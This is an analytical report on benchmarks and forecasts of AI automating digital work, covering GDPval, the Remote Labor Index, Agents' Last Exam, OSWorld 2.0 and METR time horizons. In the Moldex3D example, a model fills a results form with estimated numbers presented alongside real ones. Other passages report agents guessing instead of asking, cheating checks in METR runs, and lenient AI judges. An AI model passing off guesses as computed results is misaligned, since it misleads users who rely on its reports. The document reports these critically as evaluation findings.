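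The results also vary by type of work. Across all models, 49.8% of answers to legal tasks were at least sufficient, the lowest share of any occupational group. The share was 55.6% for business and financial operations, which includes accountants, and 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covers only paperwork and other tasks that AI can do in text. The occupations Suleyman named are therefore among the harder ones for AI, even when the work is all text.

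In their projections, Mertens and colleagues assume that the odds of success (successes divided by failures) keep growing by the same percentage each year. On the 90-minute tasks, the odds rose from 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 to about 70 ÷ 30 = 2.3 in fifteen months, or roughly 42% a year. They give no figure for 2027, but at that rate the odds would reach about 5.4 by the end of that year, a success rate of 84%. They regard their projections as an upper bound, since growth in computing power may slow. The trend is also based on little more than a year of models, so the figures for 2030 are much less certain than their narrow ranges suggest.

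The projection of 88–97% is for work that a manager would barely accept, so it is weaker support for Suleyman's prediction than it sounds. A score of 8 is closer to the middle version of his prediction, which requires the level of a median professional. No score on this scale corresponds to the top 20%, because an answer just above average and one worthy of the best person in the field would both get a 9. The projection of 78–91% for superior work is therefore not a forecast about top performers.

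The percentages are hard to interpret because nobody rated human answers the same way. Human work varies too, and about half of it should be worse than average. Mertens and colleagues could have mixed in some workers' answers and measured how often those scored 8 or 9.

### Why the scores are so far apart

The gap between GDPval and RLI scores remains when the model is the same, so it must come mostly from differences between the tests. GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the RLI. GPT-5.2 later won or tied 71% of GDPval comparisons at its highest reasoning setting, but completed 2.5% of RLI projects.

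**The pass standard** accounts for much of the difference between GDPval and the MIT study. OpenAI had other experts re-examine a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They found about 29% of its losing entries unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, they disagreed with the first judge and preferred the AI's work. The rest, nearly half, were acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If that sample was typical, at most 18% of GPT-5's work was unusable (29% of the 61% that lost). The same work would therefore score 39% when judged against one expert's work and at least 82% when it only has to be usable.

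The MIT study's results can also be converted to a win rate. In that study, 27.0% of answers were better than an average worker's and 22.7% were about equal. Counting each equal answer as half a win gives a win rate of 38% against an average worker, which is within the range of GDPval's first results. The two comparisons aren't equivalent, because the MIT figure includes many weak models and GDPval's experts were well above average, but the studies no longer seem to contradict each other.

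A more lenient standard would raise scores much less on the RLI, where a client's acceptance is already part of the pass standard. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems that judges had described in about 400 evaluations. Of the AI's deliverables, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files, with some having more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, which would fail any ordinary standard of acceptable work.

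Task length can explain only a small part of the gap between AI's results on GDPval and the RLI. RLI projects are longer, and the win rate on GDPval fell steadily as tasks got longer. But in the MIT study, AI's success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the time a task took people. At that rate, going from GDPval's median of 5 hours to the RLI's 11.5 would lower AI's success rate by about 2.4 points, while the actual gap was over 35. Within the RLI, the pass rate rose slightly with project length. The Center for AI Safety notes that current models finish in minutes some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

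The MIT slope may be too gentle. A tenth of the ratings concern scenarios that supposedly take people 25 hours or more, which seems too much work for 700 words to contain. Some workers may have estimated the time for a whole project when the AI had only written a plan for it. The times for GDPval are uncertain too. OpenAI's median for the public tasks is 5 hours, based on the professionals' own reports, but separate estimates in *Joules-to-GDP* have a median of 2.34 hours. Even that lower figure would add only about two points to the 2.4, so an error of this size is too small to make the explanation work.

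**File types.** The MIT tasks need only text, most GDPval tasks need office documents, and many RLI tasks involve video, 3D models or architectural drawings. Office files were clearly no barrier in GDPval, and its results don't show AI doing worse the further it gets from text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons when the deliverable was plain text, against 46% for PDFs, 45% for Excel files and 48% for PowerPoint. The plain-text tasks came from different occupations, so the format may not be the cause.

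More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares until OpenAI instructed it to convert its files to images and look at them before submitting. The new instructions eliminated the squares and raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points.

The RLI failures are harder to fix in this way. AI did well when it could make the whole thing in one step or write code for it, as with sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts. It did badly at architecture, games and other projects in which a person works in specialist software and keeps checking the result by eye or ear. This weakness is the best-supported explanation for the low RLI scores. For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no surface textures. Part of the difficulty comes from the test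 computers, which run Linux, so the agents can't use Photoshop or Fusion 360 and must use less capable programs.

All three studies give the AI everything it needs at the start. This probably makes their scores too high as estimates of performance on office work, but it can't explain why the scores differ. In the GDPval experiment with shortened instructions, GPT-5 had trouble working out what to do and where to find the data. In APEX-Agents, another suite that Brand and Burnham review, the relevant documents are mixed in with unrelated files, as on a real company's computers. Its tasks for bankers, consultants and lawyers take only about two hours, yet the top score in February 2026 was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. The unrelated files may partly explain the lower score, but the developers had also revised the tasks to make them difficult for AI, and an AI grader marks the answers against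 a list of required facts.

**Selection of tasks.** Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and including them "would not provide much information". That makes sense for tracking progress, but it lowers the score as a measure of all freelance work. Suppose writing made up a fifth of the market and AI could do 80% of it. Fable 5's pass rate would then be

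0.8 × 15.8% + 0.2 × 80% = 28.6%.

The MIT study has the opposite bias because it dropped tasks that GPT-4 classified as unsuitable for AI. So neither percentage measures the share of digital work AI can do, even after a tester corrects the occupational weights as described earlier.

A tester who is already paying expert judges can have them apply several standards to the same work. Each judge would first decide whether a client could use the AI's version without changes, then rank it among versions by several randomly chosen professionals, with none of the versions labelled. The first decision settles a claim about acceptable work, and the ranking gives a win rate and a rough percentile. OpenAI's judges could already rank more than two versions at a time, so the main extra costs would be paying more professionals to do each task and paying the judges for the extra reading.

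## Task suites that score computer work automatically

Judging one model on GDPval takes about 2,000 hours of expert time. A program that compares finished work with a stored answer costs almost nothing to rerun, so a tester can score a new model soon after its release. Two suites published in June 2026, Agents' Last Exam and OSWorld 2.0, rely mainly on such programs. Both give the AI a computer with working software and score the files and records it leaves behind.

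### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,490 tasks in 55 digital fields. The team asked more than 250 specialists for projects they had already completed, which had typically taken days or weeks. Some tasks are variants of one workflow. For example, programming a milling machine has 18 versions, each with a different workpiece. The paper gives 960 as both the total number of workflows and the number of tasks that outside experts submitted (another 530 were commissioned), so one of these counts may be a mistake. At publication, 323 of the 1,490 tasks still awaited a final quality check.

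Each task runs on a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, with the professional software already installed. The agent can click, type, run commands and write code. It reads from one folder and saves its work in another. The reference answer is in a third folder that the agent can't open. When the agent stops, or after five hours, a program scores the work from 0 to 1. Most of these programs first check a condition that the work must meet to score anything, for example that the milling tool doesn't collide with the workpiece. Ordinary code scores 93.2% of the released workflows, and the rest use an AI judge.

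One task comes from plastics manufacturing. Before a factory makes a mould, an engineer simulates how melted plastic will fill it, cool and warp. The agent gets a project in the simulation program Moldex3D, a list of process settings and a blank results form. It has to enter the settings, run the simulation and fill in the form with pressures, clamping force, cycle time, volume and weight. The scoring program gives zero if the form is missing, unreadable or empty. Otherwise, it accepts each number that is within 1% of a hidden reference value.

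Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 set up the project correctly and submitted a form, but it had estimated some of the numbers instead of taking them from a finished simulation. It scored 0.476, which would fit 10 correct numbers out of 21, although Sun and colleagues don't give the count.

The suite reports a mean score, which gives partial credit, and a full pass rate, which counts only tasks with full marks. This attempt adds 0.476 to the total used for the mean but counts as a failure in the full pass rate. The full pass rate is closer to how an engineer would judge the attempt, because if a form mixes real and invented numbers without marking which is which, someone has to rerun the simulation before using any of them.

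### Results by difficulty

Sun and colleagues sort about 150 public tasks into three tiers, with a few tasks in more than one. Snorkel AI, which helped fund *Agents' Last Exam*, publishes a leaderboard for the suite with results for later models.

| Tier | Tasks | Best full pass rate, June 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, full pass rate | Claude Opus 5.5, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 53.7% | 83.9% |
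| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 23.6% | 32.7% | 58.4% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 2.6% | 15.8% | 33.9% |
| All public tasks | about 150 | 24.0% | 38.2% | 63.2% |

In June, the average full pass rate on the hardest tier was below 1%, and the best agents passed one of the 38 tasks. The best combination overall was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the company's Codex harness, which passed 38.1% of the easiest tier and none of the hardest. The paper's introduction says this combination scored below 50% on the easiest tier and under 10% on the hardest, which is true only of full passes. With partial credit, it scored 64.7% and 11.2%.

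The tiers seem to be based on how well AI did the tasks rather than how hard people found them. Sun and colleagues describe the Last-Exam tier as the hardest workflows, on which most agents have a pass rate of zero. A score below 1% on such tasks is almost guaranteed, so it adds little evidence about what AI can't do. The Full-Spectrum tier is more informative because its 55 tasks cover all 55 fields.

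Scores have risen since June, but probably by less than the table shows, because some of the June models also have higher scores on the leaderboard than in the paper. Opus 4.8, for example, has 27.0% on the leaderboard and 15.8% in the paper, with the same harness. Different settings or corrected scoring could explain the difference, but the leaderboard doesn't include an explanation.

Models score higher on a newer version of the suite, which has 122 public tasks. On 23 November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with 45.9% of tasks fully passed and a score of 77.4% with partial credit. On a later list, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed 58 of the 122 tasks (47.5%). These figures aren't comparable with those from June, because the change of tasks alone can raise a score by about five points. Opus 5.5 scores 38.2% on the old version and 43.4% on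 the new one.

With 122 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 47.5% runs from about 39% to 56%, so the suite can't show whether the best AI passes more than half of such work. The score is evidence against Musk's prediction of "anything digital" so far. It has little bearing on Suleyman's prediction, because only 19 of the tasks are in business and finance and two are in law. One of the legal tasks is to calculate fees from a billing register, a small part of what lawyers do.

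### No human scores

Sun and colleagues report no human scores or measured working times for these tasks. "Days or weeks" describes how long the original projects took, and nobody timed a professional working only from the written instructions.

Without human scores, a pass rate of 47.5% doesn't show where the best AI would rank among professionals. The expert who supplied a task had done the work, but often had days to do it and background knowledge that the instructions may omit. Another professional might fail by forgetting a required file or by choosing a reasonable method that gives a different answer. The published results don't rule out that professionals would pass 90% of the tasks in their own field under the agent's conditions, which would put the best AI far below them, or 35%, which would put it above their average.

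A human baseline would be expensive. If five professionals attempted each of the 122 public tasks, at two eight-hour days per attempt, the work would take

122 × 5 × 16 = 9,760 hours,

or nearly five times as long as judging one model on GDPval. Even then, five people are too few to show where the top 20% of a field begins. The baseline would serve for every later model, but only on the same tasks, and the organisers plan to release a new public set about every six months. Someone testing a prediction should therefore choose one version and keep it until the deadline.

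### OSWorld and its successor

The first OSWorld, from 2024, does have a human baseline. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes the benchmark as 369 tasks on ordinary desktop computers. The tasks involve everyday programs such as a browser or a spreadsheet, and a typical one takes a person about two minutes. In the original study by Xie and colleagues, computer science students completed about 72% of the tasks.

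Opus 4.8 has since scored 83.5% on a revised version, OSWorld-Verified. AI has therefore probably passed this baseline, though the two scores don't come from exactly the same test. But the students were new to the software, so beating them doesn't put an AI in the top 20% of people who use it for a living. The students also failed more than a quarter of these very short tasks, which is a reason not to assume that professionals would pass nearly everything in Agents' Last Exam.

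OSWorld's successor, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 workflows with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and look up employee details in an old report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim requires. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is played by a program with limited knowledge. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index provide everything at the start, so they don't cover office work in which the agent has to ask for information or respond to changes partway through.

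The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are less closely connected to professional practice than those in Agents' Last Exam. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, about 90% came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned the trades from YouTube tutorials, software manuals and their own experiments. Two other people then completed each task, which shows that people can do them. But the developers used these attempts to correct or remove faulty tasks, so the results don't provide a fair human score.

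At launch, Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks and scoring 54.8% with partial credit. GPT-5.5 fully completed about 13%. The agents were good at clicking and coding, but they failed because they forgot stated requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and correcting their own mistakes.

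### Full and partial credit

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported OSWorld 2.0 scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The 72.6% is more than three times the 20.6% from June, but the two figures almost certainly measure different things.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which also reports OSWorld 2.0 results, defines both measures. Binary accuracy counts a task only if its final score is 1, while partial accuracy is the average score over all 108 tasks. The 20.6% is binary. Anthropic's Opus 5 leads Snorkel AI's late-2026 list of binary results with 44.3%. OpenAI's figures are very probably partial, because if they were binary, even GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of Opus 5. If the test conditions were similar, the fair comparisons are 54.8% with 72.6% for partial accuracy and 20.6% with 44.3% for binary accuracy.

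A partial score can't be converted exactly into a full one, but a rough range is possible. Fully completed tasks score 100%, so the average score on the remaining tasks is

(partial score − full completion rate) ÷ (100% − full completion rate).

Opus 4.8 averaged (54.8 − 20.6) ÷ 79.4 = 43% on the tasks it didn't complete. If GPT-6 Astra also averaged 43% on the tasks it didn't complete, its score of 72.6% would imply a full completion rate of about 52%. If it averaged 60% on them, the rate would be about 32%. Opus 5's rate of 44.3% falls within that range.

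The two measures can also rise at very different speeds. OSWorld 2.0 has about 27 checkpoints per task. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of passing each one, and that passing one has no effect on the others. With a 95% chance at each checkpoint, its partial score is 95%, but it completes only

0.95^27 = 25%

of the tasks. With a 99% chance, it completes 76%. Its partial score has risen by four points while its full completion rate has tripled. Real checkpoints aren't independent, because an early mistake often spoils later steps, but full completion can still rise suddenly after a period in which partial scores improve slowly.

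The criteria for a prediction should specify one of these measures before results come in. Full completion fits "fully automated" and the middle and strict versions of Suleyman's prediction. The lenient version allows one correction per task, which neither measure captures exactly, but a tester could approximate it by also counting tasks on which the AI missed only one checkpoint.

### Professional tasks in finance and law

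MBABench 2.0 tests work closer to what Suleyman described. It has 101 expert-written tasks in which an agent builds a financial model in a spreadsheet. In late 2026, Snorkel AI listed GPT-6 Astra first with a pass rate of 15.8%, or 16 tasks. The model passed only eight tasks when it ran in ChatGPT instead of Codex.

Scores on other professional suites are higher but still below 50%. On Snorkel AI's own suites, the top scores were 25.1% in finance (Grok 4.6) and 46.0% in law (Gemini 4 Argon). The best score on *APEX-Agents* (2026), the suite that mixes in unrelated files, was 24.0% at its launch in January 2026.

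The much older GPT-5.2 Pro reached 74% on GDPval, but different pass standards probably account for much of the gap. A spreadsheet with one wrong formula may fail an automatic check and still be better than a colleague's version. Snorkel AI also sells services to AI developers, which gives it a commercial interest in tests that current models fail. A score of 15.8% means that AI usually fails MBABench's checks, but Snorkel's leaderboard gives no human pass rates, so we can't tell how often a working analyst would fail them.

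### What automatic scoring gains and loses

Automatic scoring costs far less than human judging. On the leaderboard for the first version of Agents' Last Exam, a model's whole run is estimated to cost between $21 and $4,340, and scoring adds little to that. The 2,000 hours of human judging for GDPval would cost $120,000 at $60 an hour. Anyone with the saved files can also rerun the scoring code and get the same marks, whereas two human judges on GDPval agreed only 71% of the time.

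Automatic scoring narrows the choice of work that a suite can include. Sun and colleagues admit a task only if its result can be checked, and they reject or redesign one whose only test is to ask an AI model whether the result looks right. They wouldn't accept "design a role-playing game with monsters", for instance, but they did accept rebuilding an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. The redesigned task no longer requires the agent to invent a game that people would enjoy. Similarly, a program can check a lawyer's calculation of fees but not her advice on whether to settle.

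Including only tasks that a program can mark probably makes AI look better at digital work as a whole than it is. Developers can train a model on such tasks by letting it try many times and rewarding the attempts that pass. Sun and colleagues observe that progress tends to speed up once a field has a widely used test of this kind. A high score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well AI does other digital work.

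Automatic checks can also be too strict. In one task from Agents' Last Exam, the agent turns a recording of orchestral music into a printed score. It gets zero if it omits a screenshot of the notation program, even if the score is perfect, though few clients would want the screenshot. Other checks are too loose. The OSWorld 2.0 paper warns that if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the scoring program checks only the places along it, a driving route will pass. Human reviewers and AI agents checked OSWorld 2.0 for both kinds of error before its release.

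Defenders of automatic scoring reply that experts' rubrics can extend it to work without a single right answer. A rubric is a list of specific requirements, which a program or an AI judge checks one at a time. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) gives the example of PresentBench, in which an AI judge applies a separate checklist to each task. In OSWorld 2.0, AI judges determine 11.5% of the total score and no more than half of the score for any task. Its developers accepted a judge's instructions only after testing them on correct results and on wrong ones that looked similar.

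This is a good reply for work whose requirements an expert can list in advance, such as the three scenarios a report must include. But some of the questions in Agents' Last Exam depend on taste. For "Is the part placement and alignment correct enough to pass?", the AI judge has to decide what "enough" means. The Remote Labor Index is another reason for caution, because its checklists missed unprofessional designs and its AI judge scored the newest models far too generously. A judge can also be the same model as the agent. In the OSWorld 2.0 runs of *LongHorizon-Harness*, one Qwen model did the work, played the user and judged the parts that code couldn't score.

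Another weakness of rubrics, shared with the MIT study's nine-point scale, is that competent and outstanding work can both get full marks. With a human baseline, a tester could still rank people and AI by how many tasks they pass. That ranking would reflect reliability but not quality beyond the requirements, which may be the main reason clients pay more for the best people in a profession.

A tester can keep most of the saving by having experts review a random sample of the automatic verdicts. Suppose that an AI passes 47.5% of the tasks, and that experts reject 10% of the passes they review and accept 15% of the failures. The corrected pass rate is

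47.5% × 0.90 + 52.5% × 0.15 = 50.6%.

The correction adds only three points, but it raises the AI's score from just under half to just over half. The sample has to include failures as well as passes, because checking only the passes would have lowered the estimate to 42.8%.

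## Placing models and people on one capability scale

Scores of 47.5% on Agents' Last Exam and 15.8% on MBABench 2.0 cannot be compared directly, because the two suites have different tasks and pass standards. Suites also saturate, so anyone who follows a prediction for several years will have to change suites. School examiners face a similar problem when pupils sit different papers in different years. They can treat each pupil's ability and each paper's difficulty as unknown numbers on one scale, and estimate them all together from the marks. Researchers have applied the same idea to AI and then added people to the scale as extra candidates.

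### The Rosetta Stone model

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, give each AI model a capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))).

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0% and 100%. An AI model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If its capability is one unit higher, it scores 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and 88% on one with a slope of 2. Benchmarks that mix very easy and very hard tasks have low slopes, because scores on them rise slowly as AI improves.

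In an invented example, three AI models take two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1. The easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 0.

| AI model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 73% | not tested | 1 |
| Birch | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Cedar | not tested | 50% | 3 |

Birch's 88% on the easy benchmark gives Birch a capability of 2. Its 27% on the hard benchmark places that benchmark one unit above Birch, at 3. Cedar scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 3. Ash and Cedar never took the same test, but the formula puts Cedar two units ahead. It also predicts that Ash would score 12% on the hard benchmark and Cedar 95% on the easy one.

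The whole comparison depends on Birch. If its developer had trained it on the easy benchmark's answers, its estimated capability would be too high, the hard benchmark would seem harder than it is, and Cedar's estimated capability would be too high as well. A comparison using real data therefore requires many models that link benchmarks as Birch does. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out any model with three or fewer scores. A program adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

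The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the team fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, at 0 and its slope at 1. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The formula doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume the upward trend. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, in different units, called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

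### Adding groups of people

A capability value of 2.65 means little to someone judging a prediction about human-level work. So in March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the data as if they were AI models, using human scores from earlier studies.

| Group | Typical members | Capability | When the best AI passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | online crowd workers | 0.55 | late 2022 |
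| Skilled generalist | graduates tested outside their own field | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain expert | people with or working towards a PhD in the field | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | experts whose answers the lab treats as a team's | 2.97 | not yet, in March 2026 |
| Top performer | a mathematics medallist and a leading player of an image-based test | 4.53 | projected for October 2027 |

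The 95% interval for the last date runs from May 2027 to March 2028. Most of these groups have only two to four scores, and neither of the two top performers was doing professional work, so "top performer" here does not mean the top of a profession.

The lab got its date by extending a straight line through the three best models at each point in time. The strongest model in its data was GPT-5, released in August 2025, which scored 2.81 on the refitted scale. Reaching 4.53 by October 2027 would take a gain of about 0.8 units a year from there. Ho and colleagues found gains of 0.55 a year overall and 0.69 after April 2024. Models would reach 4.53 in about September 2028 at the first rate and February 2028 at the second. The lab's units may not match theirs exactly, but the choice of trend alone can move the date by about the width of the whole interval.

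AI progress may also have sped up since then. After an 11-week investigation of research at Anthropic, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That figure uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. If other companies' models sped up as much, October 2027 would be too late. But an apparent acceleration on a scale like this can arise by chance. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress at a constant speed, their detection method still found an acceleration 38% of the time.

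The lab also removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense that people find easy and AI has found hard. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the domain expert. Crowd workers had mostly taken the common-sense tests, while experts had mostly taken hard science tests. The scale rates tests by how difficult they are for AI, so the crowd workers earned high marks on tests that counted as difficult. Removing those tests puts experts back above the average human, but it also excludes tasks on which AI is weak compared with ordinary people. The crossing dates therefore apply only to technical and scientific questions, as the lab acknowledges.

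### Four skills instead of one

In September 2026 the lab replaced the single scale with four skills. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on specialist science questions, while many AI models do the opposite, and one number can't describe both patterns. In the new version, each test-taker has a level for each skill. Each benchmark has a difficulty, a weight for each skill and a minimum score from guessing, such as 25% on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The lab named the skills afterwards, based on the benchmarks that depended most on each one. It also raised the number of human groups to nine, including committees of ordinary people and two groups of high-school students.

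The lab ran the calculation ten times. Six runs put the human groups in one set of positions and four put them in another, and both sets fit the scores equally well.

| Skill | Benchmarks that define it | Best AI in six runs | Best AI in four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2 | probably above the average human, below domain experts | below the average human |
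| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | science exams and FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | above all nine groups | almost the same |
| Agentic capabilities | the Remote Labor Index and other long tasks | level with skilled generalists | about to pass all nine groups |

The fourth skill, "Legacy QA", covers old question-answering tests. People are ahead on it, but nobody has run the tests that define it on models newer than mid-2024.

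For fluid intelligence, the six runs project that AI will match domain experts by spring 2027 and pass top performers by mid-2028. The 2028 date isn't a straightforward update of the October 2027 date, because the lab had meanwhile moved the mathematics medallist from the top-performer group to the domain-expert group. The data also end in August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out.

There are two solutions because the data are sparse. Only 6% of the possible scores are available, or about six per test-taker, and many different arrangements of abilities can explain them. Even to reach these two solutions, the lab had to assume that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at every skill, and that a new release in a family of AI models usually improves on the previous one. Without these assumptions, the runs disagreed about what the skills were.

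Agentic capability matters most for predictions about digital work, and it is the skill on which the two solutions differ most. The lab's data include no human scores on the three benchmarks that define this skill. The best score on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026 was 15.8%, which is hard to reconcile with AI being about to pass every human group.

The four-skill formula also lets a strong skill make up for a weak one. This is reasonable for an average exam mark, but an accountant who can't use the software can't do the job, however well she knows tax law. The lab tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge. The four-skill formula still predicted held-out scores much better than the single scale did, so it describes the data better.

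### From exam questions to digital work

GPT-5 is a direct test of whether a model's place on the single scale carries over to office work. The lab placed it above the domain expert, but it won or tied only 39% of comparisons with experienced professionals on GDPval and completed 1.7% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. A model can evidently beat experts at technical questions with definite answers and still lose to them more often than not at the work they are paid to do.

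The lab warns against this inference, describing the benchmarks as simplified proxies that leave out ambiguity, social context, judgement under uncertainty and long periods of revision. When a reader objected that domain experts still have jobs, the lab replied that its claim concerned accuracy on a specific set of closed questions. In the newer version, AI ranks above all nine groups on the scientific skill, but the lab attributes this lead more to breadth of recall than to research ability. On one chemistry test, for example, the best model scored 80.9% and people with PhDs in the field scored 43.3%.

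Ho and colleagues have similar reservations about the scale. Their benchmarks favour mathematics and reasoning and cover little of the work that employers pay for. The scale leaves out speed and price. It also hides specialisation. For example, Anthropic's models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on one that uses images. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the scale, just as splitting an O\*NET task statement in two doubles its influence when a tester counts tasks.

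The scale is still useful for checking whether AI has improved between two runs of a test, even if the original suite has since saturated. To judge "most digital tasks" with it, a tester would have to build it from suites that resemble office work and have professionals take them too. Ho and colleagues say their method works with any set of benchmarks, provided enough models have been tested on several of them.

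### Difficulty measured in working time

METR, the evaluation nonprofit, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, rather than placing people on the scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If three people take 4, 8 and 16 hours, it counts as an 8-hour task. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers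 check suspicious runs for cheating.

METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rosetta Stone formula with the logarithm of h as the AI's capability and the logarithm of t as the task's difficulty. Difficulty now comes from how long the task takes people instead of from AI scores, so the result is in a familiar unit, time.

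The 50% figure is an average over tasks. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### 50% and 80% success

METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. The two lengths differ by a factor of almost 11 because the curve is shallow. At 80% success, the odds are 4 to 1, so

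80% horizon = h ÷ 4^(1/b).

With b = 2, the 80% horizon would be half the 50% horizon. The figures for Opus 4.5 imply a b of about 0.58, so each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by only a third. The model therefore succeeded at some very long tasks and failed at some short ones.

The same curve gives Opus 4.5 a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task. Its horizon at 95% success would be about two minutes, but that figure is rough because it depends on the shape of the curve far from the middle. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, since measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

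Someone testing a claim that AI can fully automate work should start from the reliability an employer would demand and find how long a task AI can complete at that reliability. This length is usually much shorter than the one in the headlines. Both lengths have grown at similar rates, however, so either can measure the speed of progress.

### Where the time horizon stands

METR's 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. By early 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what the suite could measure. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A suite can't be used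 to estimate the length at which a model starts to fail if the model fails on very few tasks. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish reportedly doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold each year.

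The update also includes work that depends on judgement, and AI did badly at it. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Horizons on a company's own work seem to be much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These numbers suggest a 50% horizon of two or three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. Agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run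 but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do on real work, and that the gap is growing. The gap was large in October, but some of it may come from the comparison. OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times, and its researchers may not give every task to the best model under good conditions. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of a particular project. METR accepts this point and has found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole.

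METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in time horizons across several fields, including computer use and self-driving, but the horizons differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A one-week horizon in programming therefore can't show whether Suleyman's prediction about lawyers and accountants is correct.

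Horizon length may also stop being a useful measure for very long tasks. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one small fault, but they can often split up a month-long project. If most year-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts this would work completely, because someone still has to understand how the parts fit together.

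### Why a long horizon is not a percentile

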